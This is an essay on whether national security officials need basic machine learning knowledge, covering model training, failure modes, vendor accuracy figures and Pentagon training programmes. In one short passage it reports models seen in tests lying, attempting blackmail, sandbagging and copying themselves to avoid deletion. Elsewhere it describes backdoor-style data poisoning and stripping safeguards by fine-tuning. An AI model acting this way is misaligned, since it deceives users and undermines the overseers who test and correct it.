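# The case for teaching machine learning basics to national security and policy professionals

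## What machine learning basics are, and who says officials need them

Since about 2020, lawyers, scholars and military officers, most of them American, have argued that officials who make national security decisions about machine learning should understand the basics of how it works. Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. The model is the fitted program that turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output. These writers usually call this knowledge AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of how AI systems work and fail to question claims about them, without being able to build them.

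### Who has made the claim

In June 2017, Ben Buchanan and Taylor Miller made an early version of the argument in *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They told generalists that some insight into the technology was both possible and "vital". The argument reached a wider defence readership in January 2020, when the website War on the Rocks published *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*. In it, Horowitz and Kahn (2020) compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, whose basics earlier generations of officials had to learn.

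The same year, Buchanan (2020) set out what those officials might study. His report, *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the introduction on the CSET site, he warns that policymakers who do not understand AI "will be a passive audience to technological pioneers charging onward". He thinks they would be slow to see what AI could do for the issues they care about and, maybe worse, would fail to see what it could not yet do.

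*Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI* (Bunnell, 2022), a book review on the national security law site Lawfare, calls basic technical literacy a "precondition" for sensible new laws and policies. Bunnell, a former general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, was reviewing a book by the former judge James E. Baker.

The claim has since become common in writing for the US Army. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, want combat leaders to understand the basics of machine learning and how new systems combine data into recommendations. A few months later, Jensen (2025) complained in *Building a New Brain* that everyone poses as an AI expert while few understand the technology well enough to apply it in war. The introduction to *Modern War Journal* (2026), from West Point's Modern War Institute, calls for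 officers who know both the potential and the limits of AI. Buchanan, who had by then advised the Biden White House on AI, told his students to "get closer to the tech" in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) broadened the claim in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*. They focused more on what the country knows than on what individual officials know, and asked for public money for research into how the most advanced models work. The writers making these arguments are a fairly small group, and some of them, including Buchanan and Jensen, teach for a living, so repetition among them shows little more than that they hold a settled opinion.

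### Data, algorithms and computing power

Buchanan's report is based on one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He calls computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad. Machine learning developers supply examples for the system to learn from, whereas older AI systems relied on knowledge that people wrote in by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied in advance.

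Take software that has to tell tanks from trucks in drone photographs. Someone first collects thousands of photographs and labels each one "tank" or "truck". The model begins as a long formula full of adjustable numbers, known as weights or parameters, with more or less random values. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The computer runs a photograph through the formula and gets a score, say a 30 percent chance of a tank.
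2. It compares the score with the label. If the label is "tank", the score is far too low.
3. The training algorithm works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have shrunk the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction.

After many passes through the photographs, the errors become small. A guide from the GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, adds the most important condition, which is that the fitted model has to generalise, i.e. capture the pattern and not merely the examples. Developers check this by testing the model on labelled photographs they held back from training.

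Deep learning, the dominant method, stacks the arithmetic in layers. CSET's glossary of AI terms uses the example of a face, where earlier layers pick up edges and shapes and later layers combine them into ears and noses. The Belfer Center primer separates supervised learning, which uses labelled data as in the tank example, from unsupervised learning, which finds structure in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, which improves a program through trial and error.

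Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. The software applies the same arithmetic to each new photograph and produces a score. Someone has to choose how high that score must be for the software to report a tank. A lower threshold finds more tanks but causes more false alarms, so any figure for the system's performance reflects a human choice about which mistakes to tolerate.

Buchanan's main illustration is GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They built a model with around 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, then trained it for days on high-performance computers. Some of its text struck 88 percent of readers as convincingly human.

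Computing power has arguably mattered most for policy. In a 2020 paper, researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic described "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls by a roughly steady proportion each time the computing power used to train it grows by a given multiple. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the paper and GPT-3 gave him and his colleagues the conviction to seek limits on chip exports to China, which the government imposed in 2022. He is judging his own policy, but the episode shows why the basics might matter to someone who will never train a model. An official who thought AI was mainly a matter of data would have had less reason to look at chips.

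### What a 2020 account leaves out

GPT-3 was a large language model, which developers train on text to predict the next word. Its successors get further training through reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. Jensen wants military colleges to supply such feedback from their students' planning work.

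Many systems are now agents as well. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding": tools, memory and planning loops. The model might produce a request to search a database, for example. Ordinary software then runs the search and feeds the result back into the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Nichols cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that in 2023 models had an even chance of finishing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. By August 2026 that task length had passed 16 hours, the limit of what METR can reliably measure. But performance is uneven in ways that someone used to judging human staff would not expect. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

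Newer AI models are harder to test. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Department of Defense's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas the newer models do many tasks and change every few months. Test results therefore go out of date quickly. *From Reliability to Fit*, a paper from the US Army War College, describes another difficulty. When software identifies enemy vehicles, people can in principle check the answer and retrain the model if it is wrong, but an intelligence assessment or a campaign plan often can't be checked this way.

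Language models also fabricate information. They are trained to predict the next word, which favours plausible text, and plausible text may be false. Kane and Chaudhry report error rates of roughly 27 to 85 percent on short factual questions in one benchmark, HalluLens. Such figures go out of date quickly, and the width of the range is more useful to an official than either end of it.

The basics now also include topics that writers in 2020 had little reason to cover. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists behaviour that researchers have seen in test settings: models lying to users, attempting blackmail, deliberately underperforming on tests and trying to copy themselves to avoid deletion. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* lists publications on agents and on AI that builds AI. Including confidential material in a question to a model can now be a risk too. According to the Air Force JAG Corps' *Large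 Language Models*, an article for military lawyers, professional bodies agree on the duty of confidentiality but differ on how to meet it.

Buchanan's triad still explains where these models come from. It has less to offer on how they behave once they have tools and instructions.

### Four ways these systems fail

Horowitz and Kahn had already named the four failures that recur in this literature, though they gave each only a few words.

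The first is brittleness on unfamiliar inputs. Training fits the weights to a set of examples, and nothing guarantees sensible scores on inputs unlike them. If every tank photograph in training came from a desert in summer, a photograph of a tank under snow will still produce a score, possibly a confident one. Writers on the subject, including CNAS, often cite the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a Defense Science Board task force, which later found that operators had no way to question the sensors once the system's assumptions stopped holding. Patriot was a simpler automated system, so it is better evidence about automation in general than about machine learning.

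Biased data can cause problems even when the inputs resemble the training data. A model reproduces the patterns in its records, including any that the record-keepers introduced. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, arrest records will show more crime there, and a model fitted to those records will recommend still more patrols. Deleting the column for race may not help much, because an address can indicate a person's race. The Belfer Center primer notes that using all the data can make predictions more accurate, but relying on data that correlate with race makes them less fair. A specialist can measure this trade-off, but somebody with authority has to decide how to balance accuracy and fairness.

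An adversary may also corrupt the training data on purpose, which specialists call data poisoning. Suppose someone adds a few hundred photographs of tanks with a particular painted mark to the training set, all labelled "truck". The model passes its tests because none of the test photographs shows the mark, but it then classifies any tank that carries the mark as a truck. The Atlantic Council has used the triad of data, algorithms and computing power to map such threats, and finds that each is open to attack by cyber, physical or electromagnetic means. Jensen and Kwon say every soldier should know how data can be manipulated. An official can at least ask where the training data came from and who could alter them.

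Nobody can fully explain most outputs. What a model has learned is spread across its weights, so an engineer usually cannot trace an answer to a single number. In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks notes that a system can also give an explanation that makes intuitive sense but is made up. Researchers are making gradual progress. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention an Anthropic method that translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary text, though it requires a lot of computing power.

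Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, doubt that teaching users to be sceptical will be enough, because commanders will lack the time to question each answer. They propose comparing the outputs of several independently developed systems and calling in a human when the systems disagree. That seems sensible, but systems that share training data could still agree on a wrong answer.

### A screening example

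Some failures need no malfunction at all, only a misleading number. The following case is invented.

A vendor offers a government a model that screens travellers. It will check 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. It catches 95 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 99,900 harmless travellers. That gives 95 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.5 percent of the 2,093 people flagged are threats.

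The vendor can truthfully call this model "98% accurate", because it classifies 97,997 of the 100,000 people correctly. But a model that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate, so this kind of accuracy is a poor measure of a model's usefulness when the target is rare.

The official should have asked: "Of the people your system flags, what share will be real threats, given how rare threats are among the people we screen?" Statisticians call that share the precision, and the frequency of threats in the population the base rate. The same model gives very different results as the base rate changes:

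| Threats among 100,000 people | Threats flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |

A vendor who tests on a sample that is half threats could thus honestly report the results in the bottom row, while the buyer would get those in the top row at the airport. For even half of the flags there to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

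The model may still be useful if a flag leads to a second look at a passport, because it narrows the search from 100,000 people to about 2,100 and keeps 95 of the 100 threats among them. It is harder to justify if a flag leads to detention. CSIS's *Help Wanted* similarly distinguishes recommending films, where uncertainty about mistakes is tolerable, from war.

Officials also need to know how well people do the same job. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Department of Defense for relying on vendors' own benchmarks. They cite a rare public comparison from 2024, in which the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, while human analysts in the same Army evaluations did so 84 percent of the time. Nobody outside the programme knows whether that gap has since closed.

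They also cite a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly put its error rate at 10 percent. The Israeli military disputes aspects of the reporting. That rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes if it applies to the people flagged, but the number could be very different if it applies to everyone the system assessed.

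## The argument for learning it, and the case for relying on specialists

The argument for teaching officials machine learning has three premises: people without technical training make or review the important decisions about AI, those decisions depend on technical facts, and advice from specialists cannot replace an official's own knowledge. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. An official who receives a vendor's accuracy figure, for example, can hand it to a statistician instead of working out what it means, and supporters of training have to explain why that isn't enough.

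### Who decides

Horowitz and Kahn expected policymakers, not technical experts, to make or review most high-level decisions about AI, including decisions about funding, operations and what rivals are building. They supported recruiting more engineers, but thought commanders and policymakers would still be the ones using algorithms "from the situation room to the battlefield." Without baseline knowledge, these leaders won't know what to ask or which of their problems AI could help with, and may be overconfident about what is feasible.

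One example comes from New York, where the city council voted unanimously in 2017 to set up a task force on the algorithms the city used. One member said of them, "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works." The example supports both arguments, because the council took a sensible step without first learning how the algorithms worked.

Evidence on how little officials know about AI is thin. The staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts", but gave no figures. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across both waves, 54 percent said they did not feel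 adequately informed to make decisions about AI (the paper's summary gives 52 percent).

That is weak support for a claim about national security, because the respondents were local politicians, and 57 percent of them thought their governments were unlikely to face AI decisions in the next few years. They also rated their own knowledge, and people who know little about a subject can feel well informed about it. About 64 percent still agreed that government should regulate AI.

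In Congress, company-sponsored briefings take the place of independent expertise, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that aides come to him saying only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". He pointed out that Nvidia has plenty of people who understand chips, but also makes its money selling them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the previous year, and Google spent $16.5 million.

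*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box*, predicts that power over security operations will move from lawyers and policymakers towards computer scientists. This partly supports the objection that generalists only sign what engineers have already decided, and it may mean that engineers should learn law. But responsibility does not move with the power. Speakers at a 2020 symposium for national security lawyers held that the commander who authorises an autonomous system is responsible for unlawful harm it causes. Officials who will take the blame have a reason to understand what they are approving, even if their approval has become something of a formality.

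### Whether the decisions turn on technical facts

The former judge James E. Baker wrote *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) for generalists who must make accountable decisions about AI. The centaur stands for a person working with a machine that may act faster than people can understand. A president facing a nuclear attack might have minutes to respond, but competing algorithms might act in nanoseconds. Baker concludes that officials have to decide beforehand what to delegate to people and what to delegate to code. The important decision therefore comes while engineers are still designing the system, when most open questions are technical.

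In a review of the book, Bunnell asks how strong a machine's prediction must be before it justifies an investigation or a military strike. Engineering can't answer that question, and a lawyer can't answer it well without knowing what the prediction is based on.

The symposium report, Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law's *National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution*, applies the point to everyday legal work. Its organisers, the institute and CSET, wanted lawyers to join projects during research and development, because by the time someone wants to use a system the main choices are hard to undo. Baker's book contains lists of questions to start with. The report's own advice suggests several:

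- Where did the training data come from, and which groups or settings are missing from them?
- How often do people in different groups get a bad result?
- How do conditions in the field differ from those in training, and who will keep measuring after deployment?
- Does the person able to spot a failure also have the authority to stop the system?

One speaker described a model trained to recognise vehicles on photographs that included box trucks on dark roads at night. The model might then misclassify an air-conditioning unit on a black roof as a truck. A lawyer who has heard that example can ask what else in a target area the software might misclassify as a truck, when otherwise they might ask only whether the system had passed its tests.

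Deeks gives examples where a technical fact decides a legal question. If the government collected training data without a warrant it needed, a system trained on that data may be tainted, but government lawyers will struggle to trace the data, especially when a contractor did the training. A somewhat similar problem arose before machine learning was common, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance.

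Deeks also writes that engineers build values into an algorithm partly through the "initial weights" they choose. If she means the weights of a neural network, this is slightly inaccurate, since those usually start out random. Her conclusion still holds, but a lawyer who took the phrase literally would look for bias in the starting weights instead of in the training data or the alarm threshold.

*Techies Wanted*, an online essay encouraging engineers to work on AI policy, gives a more direct example, though a second-hand one. An influential policymaker had not known that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, takes only a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to favour restricting the publication of some models, presumably because anyone who downloads a model can strip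 out its safeguards with little computing power. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but the argument needs more examples like it, in which someone changed a decision because of a fact about machine learning.

Several remarks at the symposium suggest that statistics and careful questioning might serve officials just as well as learning machine learning. Some speakers thought it mattered more that a system worked reliably than that anyone could explain how. We rely on other people's judgment, after all, without seeing inside their heads. One speaker described a military safety standard under which developers of life-and-death systems must show that the chance of a software failure is below one in ten million. An official can demand that evidence without knowing any computer science. The airport screening example likewise requires arithmetic and an awareness of base rates, but no knowledge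 of neural networks.

Much of this objection is right. For a model that does one fixed task under conditions close to those of its tests, a sceptical statistician is probably better protection than someone who can describe how the weights change. But it is hard to tell whether conditions are close. An official has to know that a model's behaviour depends on its training examples to see why snow, or a painted mark on a tank, could make a good test result worthless. Nor could the policymaker have learned what fine-tuning costs from statistics. According to the symposium report, lawyers are trained to be "dogged" in asking about risk, but pressing for answers is harder when the matter is technical.

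### Why not leave it to the specialists?

Officials depend on experts for nearly everything else. The standard economic argument for this is comparative advantage, the principle that each person should do the work for which they give up least, even if someone else is better at everything.

In a hypothetical office with one specialist and one lawyer, the specialist can complete 6 technical assessments or 3 legal reviews in a month, and the lawyer can complete 1 assessment or 2 reviews. The specialist is faster at both. But the specialist gives up 2 assessments for every legal review, while the lawyer gives up only half an assessment, so the lawyer should do the reviews.

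| Arrangement | Assessments per month | Legal reviews per month |
|---|---|---|
| Both split their time evenly | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| The lawyer does only reviews, and the specialist does half a review and spends the remaining time on assessments | 5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

Specialising gives the office 1.5 extra assessments without reducing the number of reviews. On these figures, a lawyer who spends half the month on technical work is wasting the office's time.

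But the table counts all finished assessments, whether or not they were used properly. Suppose a lawyer who never does technical work misuses 30 percent of the specialist's 5 assessments, for instance by quoting a laboratory accuracy figure as if it held in the field. That leaves 3.5 useful assessments, the same number the office got when both people did everything. If the lawyer misused none under that arrangement, the gain in useful assessments disappears.

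Having the lawyer spend two of twenty working days each month learning the basics would reduce output less than having lawyers do assessments. The lawyer would complete 1.8 reviews and the specialist would cover the missing 0.2, so assessments would fall from 5 to 4.6. The lessons are worthwhile if they reduce misuse of assessments from 30 percent to below about 24 percent. If misuse was under 8 percent to begin with, they can't be worthwhile, because the office was already using more than 4.6 assessments correctly.

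The two sides disagree about how often officials misuse good advice and how much a little study would help. Experiments could address both questions, and the research on automation bias is relevant to them. A fairer calculation would also treat the learning as mostly a one-time effort, though AI is changing so quickly that officials would need to repeat some of it.

Horowitz and Kahn favour having at least one person with AI expertise on every senior leader's staff, but they don't think this is enough, because experts "won't be everywhere at once" and more and more decisions will involve AI. They seem right about the volume of work, since legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, by Transformer's count. But Deeks quotes Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who observed that very few senior officials have "the time, talent and taste" to update what they know.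 Danzig meant this as a warning, but it is also a reason to doubt that teaching them will work.

### Too much deference, or the wrong specialists

Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that Washington already relies too heavily on technologists. He counts 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He thinks such people can speak with authority about how models work, but not about labour markets, copyright or education.

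His main example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts, yet the reason for the pool was the economic concern that high costs might be shutting everyone except large companies out of AI research. The task force's 104-page report has detailed plans for running the pool but only two paragraphs establishing the problem. Mittelsteadt says that market research finds computing costs are mostly not a substantial barrier. For the most advanced models, that is hard to reconcile with the scaling laws, under which performance depends heavily on computing power. But he argues persuasively that the task force should have examined whether costs were a barrier before designing a solution. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) contains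 a similar complaint, that many regulators are "overly focused on technical solutions".

But Mittelsteadt is only partly a critic of AI literacy. He endorses a bill to train federal managers in AI and wants agencies to reward staff who study it. He also gave the introduction to AI at the Syracuse symposium and helped draft its report. He opposes letting technologists lead on questions outside their field. An official with no technical knowledge would struggle to notice when they do this.

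Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute is more worried about whom the specialists work for. He regards Congress as a body of amateurs, which he thinks proper in a democracy, and wants it to employ its own experts, as it did from 1972 to 1995 at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA produced some 750 reports at the request of committee heads, under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. Kosar explains in Cato Unbound's *Congress’s Tech Policy Knowledge Gap* (2019) that its staff set out the pros and cons of different policies without telling Congress which to choose. Newt Gingrich and his allies closed the office as part of their push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year at the time, or about $45 million in today's money.

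Graves and Kosar (2018) argued in *Bring in the Nerds* for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The following year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that took on part of the OTA's mission and has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman recommended having both the GAO team and a new OTA in the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

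In October 2026, members of both parties introduced another bill to bring the office back. The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities or industry for up to a year. Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding, that similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and that this Congress had about two months left to pass it. Nobody can study every subject, and one sponsor, Sean Casten, made the case for specialists well in a press release, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026). Casten trusts himself to evaluate energy technologies, but "cannot claim the same level of expertise on cybersecurity or gene-drive technologies".

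In-house experts are only useful if someone consults them. In *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019), a reply to Kosar, Will Rinehart doubts that members of Congress would. The OTA won the respect of both parties in the 1980s by refusing to take sides, which left it with few enemies but also few defenders when the cuts came. Rinehart prefers a stronger GAO and better congressional staffing. Even supporters of reviving the OTA concede part of his argument. The Federation of American Scientists titled one of its October 2026 essays *Demand is the Hard Part*. A legislator who doesn't realise that a bill raises a technical question will not ask the in-house experts about it. Legislators therefore need some basic knowledge to use specialists well, though perhaps very little.

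Fellowships are the other main way of placing specialists. The Horizon Fellowship puts experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices. Critics say these programs too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar broadly likes them but asks why Congress borrows people it could hire.

### Advice to people entering the field

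People who advise on careers in AI policy face the same trade-off and disagree about it. The most sceptical is Jamie B, a former machine learning engineer who argues in a short online post that an online course in machine learning won't make anyone better at AI governance, and that having a few friends who are engineers would help more. Even so, Jamie B expects policymakers to have what amounts to AI literacy. They would need to be able to read a few papers on watermarking, i.e. tagging a model's output so that others can tell it came from AI, and to know that no reliable method existed when the post was written.

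The careers organisation 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. Its guide to government work, *AI policy in the US government*, rates political and relationship-building skills as highly as subject expertise and recommends law and policy degrees, but it also calls for enough fluency "to engage seriously with the technology". For researchers, *AI policy and strategy research* accepts deep knowledge of administrative law or economic policy in place of deep knowledge of the technical side of AI.

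Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who went on to do policy research at OpenAI, found it hard to imagine having too much machine learning knowledge. Under the heading *For the average law school grad, what specific knowledge is most important*, he described the returns as "approximately linear", meaning that the hundredth hour of study is worth about as much as the first. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, also written from OpenAI, expects diminishing returns, with the most to gain for someone starting from nothing. Brundage's view fits the case for teaching generalists better, because if O'Keefe is right, there is no natural point for an official to stop studying. But both men were advising people who meant to make AI policy their career, and an official with many other subjects to cover has much less time for it.

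Brundage also remarked that AI is rapidly changing which skills any given task requires, and to some extent officials can now ask an AI system instead of learning the basics themselves. An official who pasted the airport vendor's figures into a good assistant in 2026 would probably get the arithmetic and a warning about base rates, which weakens the case for memorising technical facts. But an assistant is less help to an official who sees "98% accurate" and has no reason to check it, or who can't tell a fabricated answer from a sound one. Some of the companies that sell these assistants also lobby Congress on AI regulation, so an aide who relies on one for advice about AI law faces the same problem as one who relies on company briefings.

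## How much depth is enough, and which courses teach it

Proposals for teaching officials about AI range from a single 45-minute online course to lessons in writing code. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing the basics. Knowledge of AI has roughly four levels: using AI tools, understanding how models work and fail, practicing hands-on with a small model, and having specialist skill.

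### One contract at four levels of knowledge

Suppose a government lawyer is reviewing a draft contract for software that picks out military vehicles in drone video. The vendor promises 95 percent accuracy on 6,000 test images, may resubmit the software if it fails the test, and will send a new model every three months. These terms are invented but plausible.

If the lawyer has learned only to use AI tools, she can write a clear request to an assistant and knows to check its answers. She can ask it to compare the draft with earlier contracts, and would probably catch an undefined term or a missing delivery date. A good assistant might also flag the accuracy figure. But if it flagged a dozen points, she would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

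Most writers use "AI literacy" to mean understanding how models work and fail. At this level she would ask what "accuracy" measures, and would replace it with the share of real vehicles the software finds and the share of its alarms that are correct. She would ask where the vendor filmed the video. She would also see that the quarterly model updates will each make the acceptance test out of date, and would add a clause requiring a retest before each one.

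She might also ask whether anyone has tried to fool the software. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes an experiment in which Marines got past an AI security camera by doing somersaults and crouching under a cardboard box. An enemy could do the same without knowing anything about machine learning.

Hands-on practice means labelling some data, training a small model with a little code, and testing it. Beginners often get a suspiciously good score because their test images are near-copies of their training images. This mistake is easy to make with drone video, because a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second yields 300 almost identical images. A vendor's 6,000 test images could come from just 20 clips. If the vendor shuffled all its frames before dividing them into training and test sets, frames from the same clip will be in both, and the score won't show how well the model handles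 new video. A lawyer who has made this mistake herself will know to insist on test video from flights the vendor never used in training.

She may also worry about resubmissions. If a slightly substandard model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts raise the chance to 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). The contract should limit the number of attempts.

A specialist could design the test. To be 95 percent confident that the software misses fewer than one vehicle in 100, a tester needs about 300 independent sightings with no misses, because software that missed exactly 1 percent would detect 300 in a row only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Twenty clips are unlikely to contain that many. The specialist could also build decoys and look for poisoned training data. The lawyer doesn't have to do any of this, but the contract has to give the government's testers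 the data and access they need.

Most of the improvements to this contract come from understanding how models work and fail. Practice adds two other useful ones, though a colleague could explain both in ten minutes. Practice is probably more useful for making people suspicious of high scores. That seems a good reason to give an afternoon's exercise to officials who review contracts or test results, but a weak reason to teach everyone to code.

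### What Congress asked for, and what the department planned

Congress did ask for coding. Section 256 of the 2020 defence act, reprinted in the Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy*, told the Secretary of Defense to develop a curriculum giving service members "a basic knowledge" of AI. Congress listed nine subjects:

- AI design
- software coding
- possible military applications
- the effect of AI on military strategy and doctrine
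- how AI makes decisions through machine learning and neural networks
- ethical issues
- potential biases
- potential weaknesses in the technology
- opportunities and risks

Nearly all of these are matters of understanding. Coding goes further, but Congress didn't specify how much of it service members should learn, and it limited the whole requirement to those in "relevant occupational fields".

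The department delivered its strategy in September 2020 and extended it to the whole workforce, including civilians. The strategy divided employees and service members into six groups according to what they would do with AI.

| Group | Who belongs to it | What they should be able to do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals, admirals and senior civilian executives | Set a direction for AI, recognise possible uses and judge how to apply it ethically |
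| Drive AI | Managers of AI projects, including contracting officers | Choose between possible uses, pick a team and lead a project |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, testers and data scientists | Build AI systems and put them into service |
| Embed AI | Technicians working alongside users | Prepare data and fix faults in the field |
| Facilitate AI | Product owners, interface designers and other technical staff | Explain users' needs to developers and make the tools usable |
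| Employ AI | Most of the workforce, including infantry, analysts and lawyers | Interpret a system's output and spot questionable results |

The strategy grades each group's subjects as basic, intermediate or advanced. Even "basic" means being able to perform tasks independently.

The department lacked the resources to train everyone at once. It gave priority to senior leaders, because they control budgets and policy, and to the product teams that would deliver AI systems. The first pilot, planned for October 2020, was for 84 staff who buy systems or define what the department needs. Ordinary users would be trained only when they received a system, and would learn that system's strengths and limits.

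This order makes sense for an infantry soldier, who would otherwise sit through lessons about software that might arrive years later. It works badly for the lawyer with the contract. Legal staff are in the Employ AI group, so she would get her training when the software arrived, long after she had approved the terms. The contracting officer on the same document belongs to Drive AI and could get the training beforehand. The organisers of the Syracuse symposium wanted to avoid delays like the lawyer's.

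The strategy also had a different purpose from Horowitz and Kahn's. They wanted leaders to recognise the risks of AI as well as its benefits. The department planned to teach ethics and limitations, but its priority was to deliver AI faster and on a larger scale. Its measures of success included enrolment, participants' satisfaction, their test scores before and after training, and the number of AI uses delivered. That last number would not rise if an official learned enough to turn down a bad system.

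### How far the plan got

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office, tried out an in-person seminar for generals and admirals, an "AI 101" course run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a Python programming boot camp for people who would build models, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*. Greg Allen, the office's head of strategy, expected hundreds of thousands of the department's nearly 3 million people to get some training eventually. When the U.S. Air Force and MIT offered a course for leaders in 2022, more than 1,400 people applied for 200 places.

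By 2023 the senior leaders' course lasted two or three days, with three to eight hours of reading beforehand, according to the *Talent and Workforce FY 2023 Training Catalog* (2023) from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the centre. One version was for generals, admirals and top civilians, and another was for colonels and their equivalents. Participants learned how getting and cleaning data affects the cost of a project, how to weigh the benefits and limits of machine learning in a proposed use, and how to fund, build and operate a system.

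They also learned to explain "the differences between machine learning, computer vision, and natural language processing", a slightly odd objective, since most modern software for images and language is machine learning. Still, the course was a serious introduction and required no coding. Acquisition staff had a lighter option, an online credential from the Defense Acquisition University that takes about 12 hours.

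It is much less clear how many people the department needs to train, or to what level. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills. The department had approved five AI work roles (sets of tasks and the skills they require), but had not made anyone responsible for entering them in its personnel systems or set a timetable for doing so. GAO also noted that, in interviews the department had conducted two years earlier, 11 of 16 defence organisations said they had not started planning an AI workforce because they lacked a definition.

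GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility, set a timetable and make its personnel plans consistent. In August 2024 the department promised to code the work roles by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by the end of March 2027, and said it needed more money. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information and still listed all three recommendations as open, with one partly addressed.

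These findings are mainly about specialists, but they are a problem for the view that officials should simply rely on specialists, because an official can't consult experts whom the department can't find or hasn't hired. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

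### Forty-five minutes for every Marine

The 2020 plan to train users as systems arrived depended on systems arriving one at a time, but chatbots reached much of the workforce at once. By September 2026, the department's generative AI portal had about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Training them separately for each new tool would be difficult.

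The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order issued in May, requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete the same online course by 31 December. The course takes about 45 minutes and stresses "awareness rather than technical expertise". New recruits must take it within a year of finishing entry-level training, and the Corps encourages its civilian staff to take it too.

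The course introduces key concepts and uses of AI, especially in supporting decisions. It includes practical exercises on the department's portal, though Marines using their own devices can do them with a commercial language model. A spokesman told Task & Purpose that it also includes interviews with Marine experts on policy and operational use. The Corps hopes the course will motivate Marines to continue "risk-informed experimentation" with AI tools and so work faster. Brittleness, biased data and fabricated answers do not appear in the published description, though the course may well cover them.

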